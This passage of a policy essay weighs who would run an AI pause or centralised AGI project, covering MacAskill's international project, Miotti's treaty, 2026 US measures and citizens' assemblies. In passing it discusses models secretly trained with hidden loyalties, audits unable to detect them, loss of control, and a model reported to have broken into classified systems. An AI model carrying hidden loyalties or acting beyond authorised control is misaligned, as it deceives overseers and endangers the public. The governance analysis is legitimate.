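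The two columns also apply to different people. Ordinary citizens lose if their own leader uses ASI to become a dictator, so the column with 10% applies to them. A leader who wants to become a dictator wouldn't count that as a loss, so the other column applies. With a score of 0.8 and a 35% risk from the enforcer, citizens would want their country to stay in the pause, while such a leader would want to leave it.

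If two governments run the body that enforces a pause, their leaders have less to fear from its abuses than their citizens do. The leaders might keep the pause going because they like the powers it gives them. If the pause lasts, that is therefore good evidence that it suits the governments, but weaker evidence that it suits anyone else.

### Proposals to build it in one place

Some people would solve the problem of approval by having a single project build all the most advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level general AI (AGI) its top recommendation. Others propose a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The commission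 wanted to win the race, while a shared laboratory might allow everyone to slow down. In both projects, the people who decide whether to continue would also control what they had built.

Katzke and Futerman think the national version is self-defeating. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it, the rush makes loss of control more likely, and the project endangers liberal democracy at home. Pause advocates answer their critics with an argument close to this last one.

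Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought's researchers think regulation could achieve much of the same effect without one. A merger might not slow the race with China at all. China could merge its own projects in response, and it would be politically harder for an American project created to beat China to stop at the most dangerous moment. A single project would probably have better security, but it would also attract more serious attempts at theft.

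The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no competitors, which is the drawback Davidson and colleagues stress. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can closely follow only so many companies, and one project would get all of that attention.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because of this, though the researchers call the question very uncertain. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do, and say a higher figure might reverse their conclusion. By the earlier break-even reasoning, a higher figure should reverse it if a single project were safer, but they doubt it would be much safer.

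They also sketch an alternative, equivalent to Carlsmith's domestic regulator, in which several companies keep building AI but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable systems. Another suggestion would require the leading project to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, so that nobody could get far ahead. Under either proposal, the approving body need not own a model, but the government must be able to enforce its rules on the companies.

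### A joint developer with an American majority

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has written the most detailed plan for an international project. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), he models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries set up the first global communications satellite system. The full draft, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, covers membership, votes, chips and expiry dates.

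The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and they would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless it approved them. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, though the project could change it. Other countries, including China, could join and buy shares. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

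This plan would pause development for everyone except the project. Carlsmith's question of who decides when development resumes would be left to the developer's owners, and the United States would own 52%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to place on its loyalties, need two thirds of the votes. The other eight founders together hold 15%, so the United States could reach two thirds with all of their votes or by winning over buyers of the remaining shares. Nobody could reach two thirds without the United States.

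The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, which would let any four of them block it. The plain-English treaty text in the appendix mentions only the share of votes. Without the extra condition, the other founders could lose a vote on whether the AI may serve a single country.

MacAskill offers the plan tentatively. He prefers it to a purely American project, a purely private race with regulation, or a global project under the United Nations, but one of his doubts is about the concentration of power. He has grown more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thinks commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

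Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the voting rules could matter. If the first project to build AGI used it to reach superintelligence quickly, it might outclass every army and become a world government without anyone planning it. The note argues that this possibility makes a coalition of democracies more attractive than a single government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also favours temporary terms that would be renegotiated later.

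Caplan guessed that the risk of world totalitarianism rises sharply as the number of independent countries falls towards one. A project like this could raise the risk in the same way even if every country remained formally independent.

### Whether the safeguards would bind

Carlsmith suggests that a pause institution could split oversight among several independent bodies, operate under sunset clauses that end its powers on a set date, and publish what it does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds specialised internal auditors, a team that estimates catastrophic risk at each checkpoint and is separate from the people managing that risk, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. MacAskill proposes physical controls as well.

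| Safeguard | What it could prevent | How the strongest member might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight bodies | One official controlling both the rules and their enforcement | Appoint allies to all of them |
| Sunset clause | Emergency powers that last by default | Delay the talks and keep operating |
| Publication and audits | Secret abuses | Classify the work, or ignore the reports |
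| Encrypted weights in several countries | One member taking the stored model | Keep a copy of the model while it is running |
| Kill switches for every founder | One member using the data centres against the others | Disable the switches, or move the work elsewhere |

Forethought's researchers doubt that such rules would hold in a single project. Competing companies have to sell good products, but a monopoly would do so only as a matter of policy, which its managers or the government could reverse. The researchers say they haven't seen a convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power.

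Patell and Guest (2026) treat the same difficulty more formally in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A promise made today is hard to rely on after a large shift in power, because a penalty that looks severe now could look trivial to a country whose economy has multiplied. The people in office also change, as do the intentions of those who stay. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

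They think weaker assurances could be enough to prevent a war if rivals doubt that AI will bring such dominance, or expect it to be temporary. The strongest assurances are what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action very hard or impossible instead of merely discouraging it. Kill switches come closest to this in MacAskill's plan. He suspects that the United States wouldn't accept them, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. With half the computing power on American soil, the United States could then keep a large part of the project after everyone else had pulled out.

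Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for temporary terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. National and regional satellite systems, and later fibre-optic cables, then competed with Intelsat until its owners privatised it in 2001. But satellites never gave the United States the means to ignore its partners, and competition, which MacAskill's project would ban, did much to end Intelsat's monopoly.

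Carlsmith's treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It sets no default if the members can't agree by then. If AGI had already led to superintelligence, the other governments would be negotiating with a member that no longer needed them. A firmer clause would stop the project's work unless the members voted to renew it, though someone would still have to be able to enforce the stop.

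Safeguards should work better in a body that can only approve or forbid development, because its members keep their own armies, courts and industries, and nobody gains a superior AI by breaking the rules. A government could still abuse the inspections at home. Its treaty partners would have little reason to object, so only its own courts and legislators could stop it.

If a treaty to pause AI development expires on a fixed date, the race may restart before anyone knows how to make the next systems safe, and each side may start preparing in secret months earlier. If the treaty never expires, its police powers continue indefinitely. Legislators could put an expiry date only on the powers over researchers and keep the limits on chips and training. But control over algorithms would weaken if those powers lapsed, and Carlsmith estimates that the pause might then last only a few years. Voters would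 therefore have to choose between a longer pause and a less intrusive one.

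## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and US government control

Until the summer of 2026, the question of who would run a slowdown was mostly theoretical. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. By the end of November, the government had a voluntary accord with six companies, a new task force under its intelligence chief and a promise of joint rules with China, but still no federal law limiting the training of more powerful models.

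### What the July letter leaves open

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the industry, names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

They want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They want these tools because society may need "the option to buy time", a phrase Manton Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. They turned to a government because no laboratory can risk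 slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories don't say who would use the tools. A reliable way to check that a rival has slowed down would help with almost any pause, including a mild one between countries that inspect each other. It would also help a government that wanted to hold back everyone except its own favoured project. Fortune (2026) suggests that the wording is vague because the companies were already dealing with a government that had restricted their products. The signatories sent the request to Washington, so officials there would be the first to decide what the tools were for.

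### Amodei's plans in June and September

Amodei had been more specific in a June essay on AI policy. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from sale. Like Carlsmith, he uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his example.

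Alex Amadori, who works at Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, objects that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its release. The distinction matters for tyranny as well as for misalignment, because if an agency can block only the release, the company keeps exclusive access to the model, which is what worries Forethought's researchers. Amodei's essay names the balance of power between state and society as one of five policy areas that need rethinking, but Amadori complains that it only "gestures vaguely" at seizures of power.

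On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats these as new commitments by the companies' leaders, so they depend on those leaders continuing to honour them.

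Embedded evaluators could help prevent coups, because someone working inside a company is more likely to notice a secret project, or an effort to give a model a hidden loyalty, than an auditor who sees only the finished product. But evaluators can only report problems, so someone else needs the power to make the company stop.

Under the second step, the industry itself would decide how fast to improve its products. A few companies making that decision together would look much like a cartel, which is what Dossier accused Amodei and Altman of wanting. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much to hold back, so the companies would probably need the government's permission, and officials could attach conditions to it. Global cooperation would then move the decision entirely to governments.

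### Miotti's treaty and its missing referee

In a June article in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti proposes that the United States ban ASI at home and then work with other countries on a treaty requiring each member to do the same. Members would check each other's compliance under a "trust but verify" system, as the nuclear powers have done. If a country outside the treaty tried to build ASI, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

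Miotti's treaty would give an enforcer much less power than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would. Each government would police its own companies, and the other members would watch for cheating. The article proposes no two-member council, no right to bomb data centres and no ban on research. By Caplan's reasoning, lasting tyranny is unlikely in a world of separate countries that keep their own armies and courts.

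The article doesn't explain who would decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, or whether evidence of cheating justifies sanctions. Without an independent body to decide, the members most able to punish violators would probably do so. Miotti argues that a ban is enforceable partly because a few Western and allied firms control the supply of advanced chips, but that control is also a reason to expect that the US government would make the final decisions.

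Verification is also difficult. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such images can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its chips are computing. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. The members would then have to let the ban lapse or adopt something like the research restrictions in the institute's draft.

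Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. In 2025 he and more than 800 other public figures called for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public widely consents. Public consent is the only check in any of these proposals that would come from outside governments and companies. Browne doesn't explain how to measure it.

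### The export controls that shut down Fable 5

While others were making proposals, the Trump administration was already controlling who could use the strongest models. In April, Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it was so good at cyberattacks. According to Miotti, the administration responded with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of models before release. Anthropic then released a scaled-back version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both.

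The rule about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers' nationalities. Fortune reports that customers got access back after several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials decided its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

The government may have had good reasons for this. Miotti writes that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. But the episode showed how much control a government can take without a treaty or a new act of Congress. Administration officials judged the danger themselves, and a commercial product came off the market. The remote off-switches in the institute's draft treaty would need special hardware and years of negotiation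 to do the same.

The controls also restricted only the use of finished models, not the training of stronger ones. This is close to the worst combination for the risk of concentrated power, because the companies could keep improving their private systems while the public waited for permission to use the old ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its own board in charge of the whole process.

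The accord is a single page with no legal force, though the signatories accept that its terms might later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the heads of Palantir and AMD attended but didn't sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes what the companies were to do as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

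Forethought recommends external audits as one protection against coups, so the accord has some value. However, the company would bring in the auditor, who would report to its directors. The audit is meant to show that systems are "operating as intended", which is the wrong test for a hidden loyalty, because a model that a chief executive has secretly trained to serve him is operating as he intended. An auditor would need to test whether the model obeys the law when its developer orders it not to, and the four layers don't specifically require that.

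### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

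The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the role the government should play. Trump hasn't explained what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinator, not a conventional regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when banks worked out their risk models with regulators. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high".

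Critics of a pause can point to this group, which would probably supervise the work if Washington agreed to build the tools that the July signatories want. Its leader runs the intelligence agencies and wants to win the AI race. Michael reportedly sought commercial data on Americans in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Companies coordinating on the pace of AI would also need to satisfy Ferguson, whose commission enforces competition law.

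The executive order Trump signed on 29 September tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and Eastern Eye reports that it also orders officials to propose a federal definition. This could affect any ban on superintelligence, because the law or treaty would need to define the term. An administration that uses the word for today's chatbots could make the ban cover almost all AI, or could later redefine the term so that the ban covers almost none.

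Trump has since tried to get companies to use the term "super intelligence" too. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that in October he called people who say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY!", and that on the last Saturday of November he claimed the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would need a formal process and could fail in court under the First Amendment. The episode matters here because the research restrictions in the institute's draft would have governments decide what scientists may publish about AI, and the US, whose president has been talking about speech this way, would be one of the two governments in charge.

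### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump was then still reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Bessent announced that a new dialogue on "superintelligence" would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents (speech summarised in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

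Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation that day while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply.

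Bessent gave one concrete result on television. He said the presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Rediff also gives the Chinese state news agency's more general version, in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The pledge Bessent described is close to one of the two exceptions that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over in February.

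The pledge would help prevent an AI system from starting a war by mistake, but it would do much less to prevent a coup, because a human is involved throughout in Davidson's scenario of a president who orders robots to clear the streets. A rule against the concentration of military power would have to require several people in separate institutions to approve an order, and nobody has reported that the presidents discussed such a rule.

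Like the institute's draft treaty, the talks are structured around two governments, but they are far less detailed. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". At their meeting he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An arrangement that depends on two leaders' friendship has no role for a legislature or a court, and it may not last after either man leaves office.

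Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Beijing objected. To comply with the restriction, companies that rent out computing power presumably have to know who their customers are. Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. Both measures are supposed to help the United States win the AI race, but they would also give Washington more of the information and physical control it would need to enforce a pause. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

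### Which side the events support

| Proposal or measure | Who decides | Who checks them | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not settled | Not settled | Only if someone uses the tools |
| Amodei's June plan | A federal agency | Outside testers supply the evidence | No, only release |
| Amodei's September steps | Companies, then governments | Evaluators inside each company | If the companies agree to |
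| Miotti's treaty | Each member government | The other members | Yes, for ASI |
| June export controls | The administration | Courts, if a company sues | No |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor it brings in, and its own directors | No |
| Shenzhen guardrails | Trump and Xi | Nobody so far | Nothing announced |

Of these, only the export controls have been binding, and they restricted public access without slowing development. Pause advocates can fairly argue that power is concentrating even without a pause. Even though the US has refused a pause, its government can withdraw a model from the market. It also lets companies audit themselves and wants to be first in AI.

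Critics can reply that these same people would run a pause. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants an immediate stop to new frontier training and a deal with China, with democratic government setting the agenda instead of the industry. In late 2026, that government is Trump's. Senator Sanders has called on the "new Democratic majority" to pass a pause after the midterm elections, but Trump can veto it. Even if it became law, the president would appoint the head of the new Cabinet-level agency in Sanders's bill and could normally dismiss them.

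Both sides overstate what the events of 2026 show about whether a race or a pause carries the greater risk of authoritarian rule. Suppose that the executive's present powers give it an 8% chance of making its rule permanent. A race would raise that risk by adding better AI to those powers, and a pause would raise it by adding inspectors and chip registers. If the race adds five percentage points and the pause adds three, the totals are 13% and 11%, and the race is riskier, but reversing the two additions would make the pause riskier. Those events are mostly evidence about the 8%, which is the same on either path. They provide little evidence about whether an official who already abuses his powers would gain more from a chip register or from a superhuman adviser.

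The administration went from a hands-off policy to restricting releases within one summer, and Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing them within two months. Officials could tighten or drop a pause that relied on executive discretion just as quickly. A statute with a measurable limit, public reports and a right to sue would give them less discretion, and these safeguards are easier to get in domestic law than in a deal between two presidents.

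The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger is "the technofascists" who control the technology. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would prevent nothing, and legislators should concentrate on surveillance and other uses of existing systems.

### The Free Beacon's case against a treaty

In August, *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an essay in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, argued against a treaty on different grounds. It was partly a response to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The essay's main evidence was that four countries outside that treaty now have nuclear weapons, and it added that most South Koreans want their country to have them too.

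The essay argues that American power did far more than the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies such as Japan gave up the idea of a bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, while North Korea and Pakistan ignored the treaty. It says Washington can't offer a similar guarantee against AI, because cyberattacks happen constantly and no leader would give up good defences in the hope that someone else would punish the attacker. The essay adds that open-weight models make the problem worse, because Chinese hackers have already used one against Taiwanese government websites.

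The point about hacking tools is persuasive, but it concerns AI that already exists. Miotti's ban covers ASI, and a country can agree not to build ASI while keeping its cyber defences. The essay's warning against "unilateral disarmament" applies much better to a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop the building of AI computing power in the United States, than to a treaty that also binds China.

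The Free Beacon's account of nuclear history is more awkward for pause advocates. If American power holds a non-proliferation system together, an AI treaty would also depend on a dominant country willing to reward its allies and threaten everyone else, and it would work best when that country had the most power to abuse. The Free Beacon doesn't draw this conclusion, since it wants the United States to stay ahead, and doesn't discuss what a future president might do at home with that lead.

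### Landemore's citizens' assemblies

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, objects that every side leaves out the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in the magazine Noema in August, she complains that warnings about AI treat ordinary people as a population for elites to protect, while calls to compete treat them as an audience to mobilise. She wants more people to have a say before anyone makes the big decisions, whether the danger is losing control to AI or to whichever state wins the race.

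The idea goes back at least to Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, who recommended it for AI as part of a long tradition that includes New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies. She would still prefer a global citizens' assembly, but because time may be short she now proposes three stages:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Other models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
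2. People from different countries would debate the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly under the United Nations, which could amend or replace the draft.

Smaller versions of this have worked. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta ran online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But the companies were free to ignore the results of these consultations. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a similar programme, says that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

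She acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the companies would control the models that summarise their answers. She cites an Economist investigation which found that the values of 25 leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models argue and recording their disagreements. Including China would also be difficult, because none of the three chatbots is officially available there and a Chinese company would have to run its part of the consultation under censorship.

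Other writers doubt the method itself. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on randomly chosen citizens, naming Landemore, and would focus more on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is drawn to assemblies but thinks they suit only some questions about AI.

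Nobody can choose the members of a randomly selected assembly, unlike those of the Super Intelligence Force or a two-member council. If 30% of citizens support a would-be strongman, the chance that his supporters form a majority in a random assembly of 150 is less than one in a million. In a random group of ten it is about 5%, and if he appoints the ten himself, it is close to 100%. The members also go home afterwards, so they have no powers of their own to protect. But random selection does not protect against a strongman whom most voters like, and a less popular one could still influence a hostile assembly by choosing its agenda, its experts or the AI that summarises its debates.

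Landemore's constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which has gained influence over decades. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential supplies of chips. The United States and its allies control most of the chips, so withholding them would again depend on Washington.

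An assembly might do more if legislators gave it one binding task. Carlsmith's question of when to resume development depends partly on science and partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and it is reasonable to ask ordinary citizens about the second part. A law could make the intrusive powers of a pause expire every few years unless both the legislature and a new, randomly selected assembly voted to renew them. That would answer Browne's question about public consent and take the decision partly out of the hands of the officials who hold those powers. It would work only in countries where people can speak freely, so Beijing's half of any joint pause would lack this check.
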